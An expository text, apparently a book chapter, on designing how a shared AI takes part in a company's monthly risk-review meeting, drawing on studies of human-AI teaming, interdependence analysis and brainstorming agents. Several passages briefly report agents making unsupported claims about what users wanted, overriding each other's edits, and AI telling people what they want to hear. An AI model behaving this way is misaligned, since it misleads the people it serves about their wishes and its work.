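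People with an AI partner each submitted 50 percent more ads than people with a human partner. Because a human pair has two people, it submitted about a third more ads than one person working with an AI. Independent raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where they got nearly five million views, and found no significant overall difference in clicks or cost per click.

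Ju and Aral point out that nobody in their experiment worked alone. Some of the 50 percent difference may therefore come from process loss in the human pairs, who had to agree with each other, rather than from the machine. Neither experiment had the AI work alone, so neither can show synergy.

Ju and Aral also found that the ads people made with AI were more similar to each other in wording. At Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the gap in quality between the best and worst idea in a set of five was about the same with and without AI. These findings are compatible, because five ideas can vary widely in quality and still be about the same thing. For a list of risks, variety of content matters more than variation in quality, because the review fails if nobody mentions the risk that later materialises, however well written the other sixty are.

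### Four roles

*Human-AI collaboration by design* (Song, Zhu and Luo, 2024) reviews several of the many lists of roles for AI, with entries ranging from a tool under human control to a leader who oversees others. It proposes instead classifying roles by whether the human or the AI starts the interaction, whether the AI's knowledge is specialised or general, and whether the AI analyses material or creates it. The first question is the most useful for designing a meeting, because only a machine that speaks up unasked needs a place on the agenda. Combining it with the question of whom the machine serves gives four roles, which cover most of what a machine might do in the risk review.

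| Role | Who starts | Whom it serves | In the risk review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The group | The group | Looks up last year's incidents when somebody asks |
| Personal assistant | One manager | That manager | Helps the sales manager word a risk, in private |
| Participant | The machine | The group | Writes its own risks on the shared page |
| Facilitator | The machine | The group | Asks the questions, calls on people and keeps time |

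The **tool** role is the least disruptive and probably the most common. In ScholarSpace's *Collaboration with Intelligent Systems* (2026), a collection of conference papers, Schätzle and colleagues report on focus groups with 20 professionals who had experience of generative AI in meetings. The participants valued having less administrative work but had trouble with transparency and interaction. A tool's weakness is that somebody has to think of the question. In the boardroom story by Seeber and colleagues, Sandra asks her assistant about driving restrictions only after the other system has brought them up. If the operations manager would rather not discuss the ageing boiler and the others don't know about it, nobody will ask, and a tool with access to the maintenance records won't help.

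**Personal assistant.** If five managers each have an assistant running on the same model, their ideas may become more alike. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, researchers without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. The company might well want that for a product idea that has to satisfy both departments. It is much less attractive in a brainstorm where IT and personnel were invited because they worry about different things. Many participants in the experiment kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solutions. People may also do less work. *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?* (Richter and Schwabe, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who each had a digital brainstorming agent became free riders and contributed less than in a traditional session.

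When a machine joins as a participant and writes its own risks, the managers' contributions stay the same, at least if the managers write some of theirs before reading the machine's. The machine can also bring up a risk, such as the boiler, without being asked. However, everyone has more to read, and someone has to write instructions for the machine.

**Facilitator** is the most tempting role for a collaboration engineer to give a machine, because collaboration engineering exists because facilitators are scarce and expensive. A machine that could lead FastFocus could facilitate every group, and the finance manager could stop worrying about the script.

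Indra Widi Tamtama and colleagues tested AI as both facilitator and participant in the same study. Thirty people took part in ten design thinking workshops. Each person attended one session with only humans and one in which GPT-4 chatbots on Discord replaced humans as facilitator or participant, and the researchers varied the order of the sessions. People rated the sessions with AI as more efficient but reported lower trust, whichever role the AI had. They reported about the same mental load in both conditions.

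The study does not favour either role. It relies on what people reported, doesn't compare the quality of the ideas, and with thirty people could easily have missed a difference in mental load. It does suggest that adding a machine reduces trust somewhat in either role, so the choice depends on where the group can best tolerate that loss.

Distrust does less harm when the machine is a participant than when it is the facilitator, because the managers can leave a risk they distrust off the list, but if they distrust the facilitator, they will distrust the whole list. Even a neutral leader affects which risks survive FastFocus, by choosing which entries to question as duplicates. Much of facilitation is also handling people. In the same collection of papers, Graupner, Fleischmann and Cardon report a survey of 632 members of global virtual teams, who found AI most useful for planning, less useful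 for carrying out the work, and least useful for interpersonal matters such as managing conflict. These are opinions, and a current model may be better at managing conflict than the respondents expected. But the managers have little to gain from testing this in the risk review, because the finance manager can run the process after some practice.

### One machine for the group, or one for each manager

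If the managers start using AI in the meeting without planning how, each will probably bring their own assistant. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team of agents each serving only one, across 77 scenarios and up to five recent models. The users were simulated and always competed for something scarce.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, while a team of personal agents that ran on the same model and could message each other achieved 30 percent. Part of the trouble was that many agents did nothing. As the team grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

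In another setting, the agents arranged a group meal or a booking, and one user had a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before reading the message. Agents also overrode each other's edits and made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

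Personal agents can avoid this. In a simulated clinic, giving every agent three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. In the computing scenarios with 4 and 8 users, adding an agent that only directed the others, and was told to rank jobs by value, also beat the coordinator. But each remedy worked for its own setting, and the researchers had to find it by diagnosing what had gone wrong there. A designer who chooses five personal agents has to do this diagnosis for all five, work that using one shared machine would mostly avoid.

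How far this applies to the risk review is debatable. The agents in *Worse Together* cancelled jobs and booked appointments, while assistants in the review would only write on a page, and five managers would read everything. But the short list has only ten or so places, and not every manager wants their department's risks on it. An assistant that faithfully serves the operations manager will help keep the boiler off the list. The best reason for having a machine in the review was that it has no department to protect, and giving each manager their own assistant removes that advantage.

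Han and Ren, in another ScholarSpace paper, found instead that pairs communicated more effectively when only one member could use AI than when both or neither could. They had 60 pairs do a task without AI, then randomly assigned them to conditions where either both members or only one had access. In the unequal pairs, the person with AI communicated more dominantly, and the difference in style between the two members grew. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) argues that unequal access also improves productivity, and links this to how members interact and the diversity of their thinking.

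The comparison with no access is weaker because every pair did the task without AI first and had more practice by the time AI was introduced. The comparison between unequal and full access was properly randomized, but it isn't a good reason to give the machine only to the finance manager. In the 2026 experiment, unequal access improved communication by making one of the two people more dominant. A pair may need somebody to take the lead, but the risk review already has a leader, and one department felt picked on last month, so it doesn't need more dominance. The result does show that equal access isn't automatically the best arrangement, even if it sounds fair.

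Privacy is the best argument for personal assistants. An assistant that reads only the personnel manager's files, and answers only the personnel manager, can't put a colleague's sick leave on the shared page. A shared machine can be equally safe only if it reads only what all five managers may see, which makes it less useful. Incident reports, insurance claims and supplier contracts would probably be enough for the risk review at first, and the managers can decide together whether to add more.

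### Whether the machine is a teammate

Some people will object to calling work with a machine teamwork. A common definition of a team, which a University at Buffalo (2025) research news article describes as classic, is a group of people with complementary skills and shared goals who are accountable to each other. Other traditional definitions emphasise a shared understanding of the task. It is hard for a machine to be accountable or to share that understanding.

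Accountability is the harder problem, because the machine has no stake in the outcome. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) want organisations to treat AI as a genuine team member, but even they accept that it cannot be entirely responsible for decisions or actions. They get around this by using a different definition of a team, which requires common goals, assigned roles and interdependence but not accountability. They also warn that AI may tell people what they want to hear.

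The critics have some evidence on shared understanding. Schmutz and colleagues report that people in mixed teams generally feel they have less shared understanding of the work than people in all-human teams do. In one of the studies they cite, participants said in interviews that the AI had made it harder to develop a shared understanding. But the "AI" was a person whom the researchers had presented as a machine, so the label caused the problem, at least in that study.

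Richter and Schwabe defend the word "team" while granting most of what the critics say, including that AI lacks consciousness and intentions and does not understand goals as people do. They think collaboration is effective because the members' contributions complement each other, and a machine can contribute in this way without understanding anything in the human sense. They also argue, on practical grounds, that people tend to treat computers as agents anyway, and that the more human-like a machine's behaviour is, the more people can rely on the skills they already have for dealing with each other.

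Complementary contributions are not enough to make a machine a team member, because a spreadsheet would then qualify. If we also require a machine teammate to do more than respond to commands, the disagreement with the critics is narrower than it first looked.

Ju and Aral's experiment suggests that the skills people have for getting along with colleagues aren't the ones that get good work out of a machine. Of the people with an AI partner, 94.5 percent realised it was an AI, and those who did sent more messages about the task and fewer social ones. People with AI partners tended to make fewer and worse ads when a larger share of their messages was social, whereas human pairs tended to make more ads. These are correlations, and people who are at ease with AI might both recognise it faster and use it better.

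Much of the dispute over the word "teammate" depends on what the word is meant to decide. If it decides who is accountable for the result, the critics are right, and it would be a mistake to design a process in which the machine owns a risk. Richter and Schwabe are right if it decides who gets a turn, because a machine that writes risks on the page takes a turn whatever people call it. A designer can accept both points, and then only some design choices depend on whether the machine counts as a teammate.

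Whether the machine is a tool or a participant, people answer for the plans and make the final decisions, and somebody has to check what the machine writes. If it is a tool, the designer teaches the managers how to question it, leaves it out of the agenda, and doesn't count it when checking whether the group is too large for OnePage. If it is a participant, the designer writes a script for it, decides when and how much it writes, and counts its contributions towards the limit.

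How to describe the machine to the managers is a separate choice from how to script it. Schmutz and colleagues note that trust in AI tends to fall over time because people expect too much at the start, and in the survey by Graupner and colleagues, ratings of AI's usefulness also fell over time. The risk review meets every month, but both field experiments lasted a day or less, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about repeated use. It seems wiser to script the machine as a participant but introduce it to the managers as a program that suggests risks, with no name or job title, since they probably won't mind having expected less if it turns out to be good.

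### The machine's role in the risk review

The five managers should share one machine, which joins as a participant for the twelve minutes when they gather risks. It writes its own risks on the shared page, labelled as the machine's. It reads only documents that all five may see, and it doesn't vote. The finance manager leads the meeting.

The Procter & Gamble experiment is the main reason for using the machine only there. In that experiment, AI improved the ideas people came up with, but people without it were better at picking their best one. The managers pick ideas during FastFocus and StrawPoll, so the machine isn't used in either. The experiment used an early model and pairs of near-strangers, and a newer model may well be better at picking than five tired managers at minute 37. If so, the company can extend the machine's role later and will have lost little by waiting.

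A tool is the next best role after participant. It is cheaper, it interrupts nobody, and no experiment described here shows that a participant does better than a tool in a group of five. A participant is still the better choice for this review because the risks that hurt the company are likely to be ones that no manager thinks of or wants to mention, and nobody will ask a tool about those. If the company mostly wanted better descriptions of risks it already knew about, a tool would be the right choice.

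The case for adding the machine at all is less certain than the choice of role. There is only thin evidence that AI helps people who already work together, and the machine will give them more to read. The designer can test it with little effort before it joins a meeting, by giving it the documents that were available before some of last year's reviews and asking it for twelve risks each time. The managers can then check whether it raised any risk they had missed that later cost the company money. If it finds no such risk in, say, six attempts, the review should stay as it is.

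## Dividing the work between people and machine

The machine in the risk review now has a role, but the designer still has to decide who will notice if it gets a risk wrong, whether it could take over a chore such as merging duplicates, and what the managers would need to see if it did. Engineers worked on questions like these for aircraft and control rooms long before language models existed.

### Giving each job to whoever does it better

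In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. On their list, machines were faster, stronger, and better at repetition and calculation, while people were better at recognising patterns, improvising, exercising judgement and storing large amounts of information for a long time. With a list like this, a designer can break a job into functions and give each one to whichever side is better at it, which is called function allocation.

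Levels of automation allow a task to be shared in degrees, rather than assigned entirely to the person or the machine. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the person makes and carries out every decision. At level 10 the computer acts on its own and informs the person only if it decides to. Later designers let systems change level while running.

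In the risk review, function allocation would have the machine list risks, merge duplicates and write the record, while the managers rate the risks and make the decisions. This division is obvious and reasonable, but it assumes that the managers can start rating directly from the merged list. If the machine has merged two risks that only sound alike, nobody is responsible for noticing.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, make this objection in general form. They quote the organisation theorists March and Simon, who observed that if you take the assignment of tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated". Changing the level of automation as circumstances change doesn't solve the coordination problem, because someone still has to predict how the change will affect everybody else's work.

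Johnson's team learned this through a 2013 competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it, which made grasping entirely the robot's job. The script kept failing because the robot couldn't check its grasp, and the operator, who could, no longer had the chance. The team made the script pause before each step to show what came next, but the operator could still only abort and start over. The script became useful once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. In the five competition runs of this task, the team used fifty scripts, intervened in half of them, and recovered from all eight that failed.

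The team won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up had 39. This is good evidence that the robot and operator needed each other's help. It is weaker evidence for the design method, since its developers were on the winning team and may just have been better engineers.

### Four kinds of interdependence

Interdependence means the ways in which one member's work needs, or is improved by, another's. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, use four kinds from research on human teams, and the risk review contains all of them, or could:

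- **Pooled:** members contribute separately and someone adds up the results. StrawPoll works like this, since each manager rates alone.
- **Sequential:** one member has to finish before another can start. The managers can't rate the short list until it exists.
- **Reciprocal:** two members go back and forth. A manager might ask the machine for details of an incident, then reword the risk and ask again.
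- **Intensive:** everyone works on the same thing together, as the managers do in CrowBar when they argue about a rating.

Gathering risks on OnePage is between pooled and intensive work, because the managers write separately but can build on what they read. A machine is easiest to add to pooled work, where the group can leave out a bad contribution, and hardest to add to intensive work.

Hughes and Habli also distinguish functional roles, where members do different jobs because of their expertise, from divisional roles, where any member could do any part. The machine and the managers have nearly divisional roles when they gather risks and functional roles when they decide what to do. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams by characteristics like these and found five distinct types of team. They doubt that results from one type apply to another, so we may learn little about CrowBar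 from an experiment with one person and one AI adviser.

The four kinds describe how work flows between members, but not what a designer should build to support it. Johnson and colleagues add a distinction between hard dependencies, which the members must manage to do the task at all, and soft ones, which are opportunities to do it better. Telling others "I'm running late" addresses a soft dependency, because the meeting would go ahead without the message. They also point out that fixing one dependency can create another. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, the managers who use a machine to raise risks they would have missed now need a way to check those risks.

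### Interdependence analysis, step by step

Johnson and colleagues turn these ideas into a table that a designer fills in. The designer first breaks the task into subtasks and writes down what each requires, such as knowledge, skill or time. Then the designer lists the possible performers of each subtask and, for each performer, the members who might support them. A colour records how well each could do it, and its meaning depends on the column:

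| Colour | For the performer | For the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The table below gives the ratings for the risk review in words instead of colours. They are plausible guesses for a current model that reads incident reports, insurance claims and supplier contracts. In practice, a designer would base them on trials.

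| Subtask | What it requires | Managers do it | Machine's support | Machine does it | Managers' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect risks | Knowledge of the business, on file and off it | Unreliable | More reliable | Partial | Needed |
| Merge duplicates | Knowing what each phrase means in this company | Reliable | More efficient | Unreliable | More reliable |
| Rate likelihood | Past frequency, and what has changed since | Unreliable | More reliable | Unreliable | More reliable |
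| Challenge ratings | The reasons behind a rating, and the nerve to question it | Unreliable | More reliable | Partial | Needed |
| Decide on action | Knowing who has the time and means to act | Reliable | More efficient | Partial | Needed |
| Record | Accurate writing | Reliable | More efficient | Unreliable | More reliable |

The machine's rating for collecting risks is "partial" because some risks aren't in any document. There is also some evidence that people and machines each find things the other misses. In a ScholarSpace paper, Yuan, Specker and Schwabe (2026) had 66 people generate ideas in teams of three humans and four AI teammates, and half of the top ideas came from the AI. Since the AI teammates outnumbered the people, people produced slightly more top ideas each, on average, than the AI teammates did. The people also reported losing attention and confidence, and preferred teams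 in which machines weren't the majority.

A single column for "managers" also hides the differences between them. The operations manager knows most about the ageing boiler but is least likely to mention it. Johnson and colleagues allow a column for each individual, which is worth the extra work for any subtask where the members differ this much.

The designer checks the table for subtasks that one member can't do alone but another can help with, subtasks that one member does unreliably but another can back up, and overlaps that might save time. The designer then chooses which of these options to support. For the risk review, two look worth supporting now: the managers and the machine both collect risks, and after the meeting the machine drafts the record for the finance manager to check. Rating and challenging would also benefit from support in principle, but the evidence that AI helps people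 choose well is poor, so the managers do those subtasks themselves.

The next step is to work out what team members must be able to see, predict and influence in each chosen arrangement. Johnson and colleagues call these observability, predictability and directability. Their example is an older robot that could avoid obstacles but couldn't reliably tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help only if the robot predictably asked before going on, the person could see the obstacle, and the answer changed what the robot did. The robot's designer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

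| Arrangement | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and machine both collect risks | The managers see which risks are the machine's and which document each comes from; the machine can read the whole page | The managers know when its risks will appear and roughly how many to expect | Any manager can strike out one of its risks |
| Machine drafts the record, finance manager checks it | The draft appears next to the final list | The draft arrives the same day and adds nothing to the list | The finance manager corrects it before anyone else receives it |

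The aim is to have enough of each quality, not as much as possible. A paragraph of reasoning under each of the machine's risks would make the machine more observable, but nobody could read it all in twelve minutes, so the name of a document under each risk is enough.

### When the machine gets better at a subtask

Suppose a new model comes out and the designer gives it the raw lists from the last six meetings. It merges the duplicates almost exactly as the managers did, and where it differs, the managers agree its version is just as good. Its rating for this task goes from "unreliable" to "reliable", and the managers' support in that row now adds almost nothing. The obvious next step is to have the machine merge the list before the managers see it and to cut FastFocus, the shortening step, from twenty minutes to ten.

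But FastFocus also clarifies what each item means. Without the leader's questions about possible duplicates, the sales manager may take "supplier failure" to mean late deliveries while the finance manager takes it to mean bankruptcy, and the average of their ratings will mix two different risks. So an improvement in the second row of the table makes the managers worse at the task in the third.

For this reason, Johnson and colleagues want designers to re-examine the whole table after every change. They cite the "substitution myth", Christoffersen and Woods's term for the belief that a machine can replace a person at one step without changing the rest.

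The solution resembles the one for the hose. The machine proposes groups of duplicates but deletes nothing, and the original wordings stay visible under each group. The finance manager reads the larger groups aloud, and any manager can split one. If this takes five of the ten minutes saved, the managers can spend the other five discussing disagreements, which they do less reliably than merging duplicates.

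### Able, willing and allowed

The table rates the machine "partial" at deciding on action because it doesn't know who is overworked this month. If the company gave it everyone's calendar, the rating might rise to "reliable", and nothing in the table would then stop a designer from letting it assign the risks. The table omits the main objection, which is that the machine has no authority over the managers and can't answer for a plan that fails.

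*Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) extends the method to cover such cases. For each subtask, the designer considers whether the person could do it alone, the machine could do it alone, or they could do it jointly. For each option, the designer answers yes or no to whether they can do it, whether they will, and whether external factors, such as rules and safety, allow it. A single no rules the option out. The table then shows which of five arrangements are feasible given the remaining options: person alone, person with the machine's support, machine alone, machine with the person's support, or both together by necessity.

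In one example, a person and a machine make fries together. The machine isn't allowed to hold a knife, so only the person can chop. The person doesn't know how to fry and is afraid of getting burnt, so only the machine can fry. Either or both can wash the potatoes, so the designer has to decide who does.

In the risk review, the operations manager is able and allowed to raise the boiler as a risk but may not be willing. The machine is able to raise the boiler if an incident report mentions it. It is not allowed to decide on action, however capable it becomes. Willingness is harder to interpret for a language model. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat machines as agents with intentions, but the designer can ask more modestly whether the model does the job when told to or tends to agree with whoever spoke last. A model that could challenge ratings but usually agrees with them counts as unwilling.

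Centeio Jorge and colleagues first tried the framework on four researchers, who found filling in 24 cells per subtask overwhelming, so the team cut the number. Two firefighters and three researchers then used the shorter version to plan how a robot might search a burning building. The group agreed on a result, and four of the five said the table would help with planning. They struggled with the roles, because it was unclear who is doing the moving when a firefighter steers the robot by remote control. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting that subtask into choosing a direction and physically moving. The participants also wanted a way to choose between feasible options, which the table doesn't provide. Nobody has yet compared teams that used the framework with teams that didn't, so its main proven benefit is getting people to discuss the right things.

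### Patterns and handovers

Starting from an empty table each time is slow. A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines share a type of task. Van Diggelen and Johnson introduced the idea, and van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, derived three patterns from a workshop on firefighting, repairs, wildlife monitoring and emotional care for children:

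| Pattern | Who does what | Use it when |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisor, human performer | The AI recommends options and the person chooses | The person can judge options but might not think of enough of them |
| AI performer, human assistant | The AI works alone, asks for help when it needs it, and gets the task back afterwards | People are short of time but should make some of the decisions |
| AI performer, human validator | The AI works alone and the person checks the information it provides | There is too much information for a person to process, or the work needs ethical supervision |

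In the risk review, drafting the record fits the validator pattern. Like a thinkLet, each pattern has a name and advice on when to use it, but a thinkLet also has a script and a track record. Van Zoelen and colleagues hadn't yet evaluated their patterns in working systems, and few people from the fields concerned attended the workshop. For now, the patterns are most useful for splitting up the task, and the designer still needs a thinkLet for the technique. *Team Design Patterns*, an online collection from TU Delft, describes a set of patterns for disaster response, each marked as provisional or supported by evidence. Designers in other fields could benefit from marking their patterns the same way.

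Patterns can also serve the purpose of interdependence analysis more directly. Schraagen, a psychologist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, used them to provide observability, predictability and directability in several mixed teams.

A division of work also has to cover how tasks are handed over. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) argues that patterns should state the conditions and procedures for transferring tasks. In one of its examples, a drone operator notices civilians in view, which turns a technical task into a moral one. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a practical handover procedure for programming, in which the agent suspends its work and asks a person for one specific decision, and the system records the exchange.

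The same procedure would suit the record of the risk review. If the final list names two owners for one risk, the machine stops and asks the finance manager which is correct, notes the answer, and finishes the draft. The assistant pattern relies on the AI to recognise when it needs help, but language models can be wrong without showing doubt. It is therefore safer to have the machine ask when it meets a problem anyone can check, such as a missing owner or two documents that disagree, than to tell it to ask whenever it is unsure.

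### Designing how far people rely on the machine

Even a sensible division of work fails if people accept the machine's contributions when they shouldn't. Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Over-rely On Help From Artificial Intelligence In Problem-Solving*, found that people over-rely on AI more when it offers help unprompted than when they ask for it. Unprompted help makes them more likely to doubt an answer they already had right.

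This is awkward, since the machine was added to the risk review to contribute without being asked. The problem is smaller when the managers are collecting risks, because adding one to the list doesn't make anyone else's wrong. It would be serious during rating, when a manager who correctly rates a risk 2 may well move to 4 after seeing the machine's 5.

In another of the ScholarSpace papers, the same researchers (2026) propose a design feature named Intelligent Helping. The system varies the type of help it provides to steer people towards relying on the AI where its judgement is better, while people keep full control of the decision. The experiment combined four typical performance profiles with four treatments, and suitable treatments significantly improved "complementary team performance". This is another term for synergy, which researchers have rarely observed, as Hemmer, Schemmer and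 colleagues note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*.

This suggests a cautious way to bring the machine into the risk review's ratings one day. The managers rate first. For risks with a long record, such as late deliveries, the finance manager then shows them how often the event happened in the last five years. For risks that depend on people, such as whether a key engineer will resign, the machine provides nothing. But somebody has to know in advance where the machine is better. A researcher can learn this from an experiment with known answers, while a company may wait years to find out whether a risk rated 2 should have been a 4.

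The steering also raises an ethical question, because whoever chooses the type of help influences the managers' decisions even though the managers formally keep control. The managers should know the rule and agree to it.

### Authority that depends on the task

A scale like Sheridan and Verplank's invites designers to give a machine one level for everything. Hasan and colleagues propose a metamodel, a general template for describing software-engineering methods, in which autonomy belongs to a situation instead of to a machine. They write it as a function:

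AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

A member's level determines whether it may carry out tasks, split them into subtasks, start new tasks, or change the collaboration itself, for example by adding members. At level 0 the member is a passive tool that may do none of these. At level 1 it may only make suggestions. At level 2 it carries out tasks that others assign, at level 3 it may also split and start tasks, and at level 4 it may do all four under human oversight.

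The worked example is a tool in which AI agents help a person write and prioritise software requirements. While one agent writes the requirements, the developer and tester agents only make suggestions, so they are at level 1. When the team prioritises the requirements, each produces its own ranking that counts towards the result, so they move to level 2. The task and the way the agents work together change, but the agents stay the same.

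In the risk review, the machine would work at level 2 when collecting risks and drafting the record, and at level 1 when merging duplicates if the managers adopt the proposal-and-split arrangement. It would have no part in rating, challenging or deciding. An hour-long meeting doesn't need level 3 or 4. If the machine could invite a second machine to the page, the limit on ideas would have little effect.

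The metamodel has not been tested empirically, and it leaves out the central question of interdependence analysis, which is who supports whom. For example, two designs could both put the machine at level 2 for merging, but the managers could catch a mistake only in the one that shows the original wordings. The levels are a good way to record a decision the designer has already made by other means.

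### Whether the table survives the next model

Each new model does largely make the ratings obsolete, and a sceptic could say that all of this is therefore wasted effort. Fitts's list is an example, since few people today would claim that humans are better than computers at storing large amounts of information. Of the four rating columns in the risk review's table, only "managers do it" is independent of the machine, so a new model could change 18 of the 24 ratings. Participants in the study by Centeio Jorge and colleagues also complained that they would have to fill in the table again whenever the context changed.

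The rest of the table lasts much longer, because the subtasks, their requirements, the managers' strengths and the machine's permissions don't depend on which model the company uses. Johnson and colleagues expected the ratings to change, and wrote that the table "needs to evolve with the design". Hasan and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that authority can shift from people to AI without any change to the underlying process, since letting the machine merge duplicates meant rethinking FastFocus. But revising one activity is still much less work than designing the meeting again.

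The designer can keep the effort small by writing the model's name and a date next to its ratings, saving the raw lists from each meeting, and running them through any new model before the company adopts it. This takes an afternoon for merging and recording. There is no quick test for rating likelihood, so the designer shouldn't raise the machine's rating for that task just because a new model is better in general.

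If models keep improving, the machine may eventually rate "reliable" in all six rows. Asking who can do what would then no longer help divide the work, and the division would depend on what the managers are willing to leave to the machine and what they must be accountable for themselves.

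## Writing the machine's instructions and setting how much it contributes

To start a OnePage brainstorm, the finance manager reads out the question, clears up any misunderstandings, announces the time limit and lets everyone type. The machine needs the same information, but someone also has to tell it whose point of view to take, how long each written risk should be and how many to write. The AI-ThinkLet is a format for writing down these instructions.

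### The parts of an AI-ThinkLet

Schwabe and colleagues began developing the format in 2023 with a company that sells group support systems. They wanted a brainstorming agent that behaves like an ordinary participant, so that a group gains a member at no extra cost. They would consider more specialised roles once they understood how this one works.

They kept the tool, setup and script of OnePage for the people, and added a description of the agents taking part, a setup for them and a script for them. The agents' setup is mostly a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before anything else. It has four parts:

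- the brainstorming question or task
- the agent's role and the perspective it should adopt
- the language, style and tone of its contributions
- any further information it should take into account

The sample prompt also contains Alex Osborn's four rules for brainstorming: aim for quantity, don't judge, encourage wild ideas, and build on other people's ideas. Outside the prompt, the designer chooses the model, settings such as temperature (how much the model's answers vary), and when and how much the agent contributes. It might write at fixed intervals, supply a set share of the ideas, step in when people go quiet, or wait until someone asks.

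The script runs each time the agent is due to write. It is a chain of three prompts:

1. Read the tone. The agent receives the question and all the ideas so far, and analyses their overall tone.
2. Generate ideas. It writes several ideas in that tone that differ from the existing ones.
3. Select one. It picks the idea that it rates as most creative and most useful to the group, and only that idea goes on the page.

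A designer can read the output of each step in the chain and see where a bad idea came from, which would be harder with one long prompt. But the sample prompts don't quite fit together. The system prompt instructs the agent to build on other people's ideas, while the prompt for generating ideas calls for different ones. Osborn's first rule is to contribute as many ideas as possible, but the agent should supply only a limited share. The chain also has a step for matching the tone of the group's ideas but none for matching their length.

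### Where the instructions come from

Schwabe and colleagues found that the instructions an agent needs fall into four groups, depending on where a designer would look for them.

| Source | What it supplies | In the risk review |
|---|---|---|
| The thinkLet | Question and rules | "What could cost us money or customers in the next three months?" |
| Higher layers of the design | Role and perspective | Look for risks that are in the documents but not on the page |
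| What experienced facilitators add tacitly | Tone and length | One plain sentence |
| Technology | Model and its settings | The model's name and version, with the date |

The role belongs to a higher layer because it should follow from the goal, as the choice of managers does. The risk review is meant to find risks that nobody has under control, so "you are a creative brainstorming assistant" would be a poor role for it, though it might work well for writing a marketing slogan.

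Length is easy to forget as well. In two other projects the developers had to add a word limit after trying out their tools.

### The test with six groups

The first trial took place in a university class on collaborative technologies, with 42 students in six groups of seven. Each group brainstormed twice for twelve minutes, once about how the computer science association could attract members and once about how to improve learning at the university. A GPT-4 agent joined one of the two sessions. The students didn't know what the experiment was about. The researchers left one latecomer out of the analysis.

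On average, the groups produced 67.0 ideas with the agent (52.5 from people and 14.5 from the agent) and 49.3 without it. So people wrote no fewer ideas when the agent was there, and perhaps slightly more, though six groups are too few to be sure.

Schwabe and colleagues had set seven requirements for the agent beforehand, and it met only some of them:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Contribute ideas to the platform | Met |
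| Understand the question and contribute relevant ideas | Met |
| Know the existing ideas, and either build on them or add something new | Partly met: it mostly added new ideas, and sometimes repeated one with superficial changes |
| Match the group's tone and language | Mostly met, but its ideas often had a headline followed by a description |
| Match the length of the group's ideas | Not met: its ideas were typically longer |
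| Match the group's pace | Partly met: it exceeded its set share |
| Contribute ideas as valuable and creative as people's | Not met: the students rated them as less promising |

The conflicting prompts may explain some of this. An agent prompted for different ideas will rarely build on old ones, and one that reads only the tone is unlikely to be brief.

The students rated the ideas for importance at the end of each session. A randomly chosen student idea was rated higher than a randomly chosen agent idea about 76 percent of the time. Prejudice against machines can't explain much of the gap, because 33 of the 41 students could not tell whether an AI had taken part in either session. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4, and Schwabe and colleagues had already revised the agent by the time they published.

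Schwabe and colleagues put the agent's share at 20 percent, but 14.5 out of 67.0 ideas is about 22 percent. Perhaps they averaged the six groups' shares. To stay at the 14 percent the moderator had set, the agent should have written eight or nine ideas alongside the 52.5 that people wrote. It wrote almost twice the average student's 7.5.

The trial also broke the technique's rules, which allow a group of seven less than ten minutes, not twelve. The participants may therefore have had trouble keeping up even before the agent added anything, and a smaller group might find the same agent easier to cope with.

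### How many ideas are too many

With one agent, the student groups stayed below OnePage's limit of eighty ideas. If a second agent had written as much as the first, the total would have been 52.5 + 14.5 + 14.5 = 81.5, just over the limit.

This calculation assumes that people still write 52.5 ideas, that the first agent does not affect the second's speed, and that an idea is equally tiring to read whoever wrote it. The last assumption favours the machine, because its ideas were longer. The limit of eighty is a rule of thumb from the original technique, which was not designed with machines in mind, so there is little reason to treat 79 ideas as safe and 82 as dangerous.

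How the designer sets the agents' output matters as much as how many agents there are. If people write *H* ideas and each of *n* agents supplies a share *s* of the total, the total is:

*H* / (1 − *ns*)

Two agents that each kept to 14 percent would bring the page to about 73 ideas, which is fine. If each wrote the 22 percent that the agent actually reached, the total would be about 93. The problem with setting a share is that every extra idea, including another agent's, allows each agent to write more.

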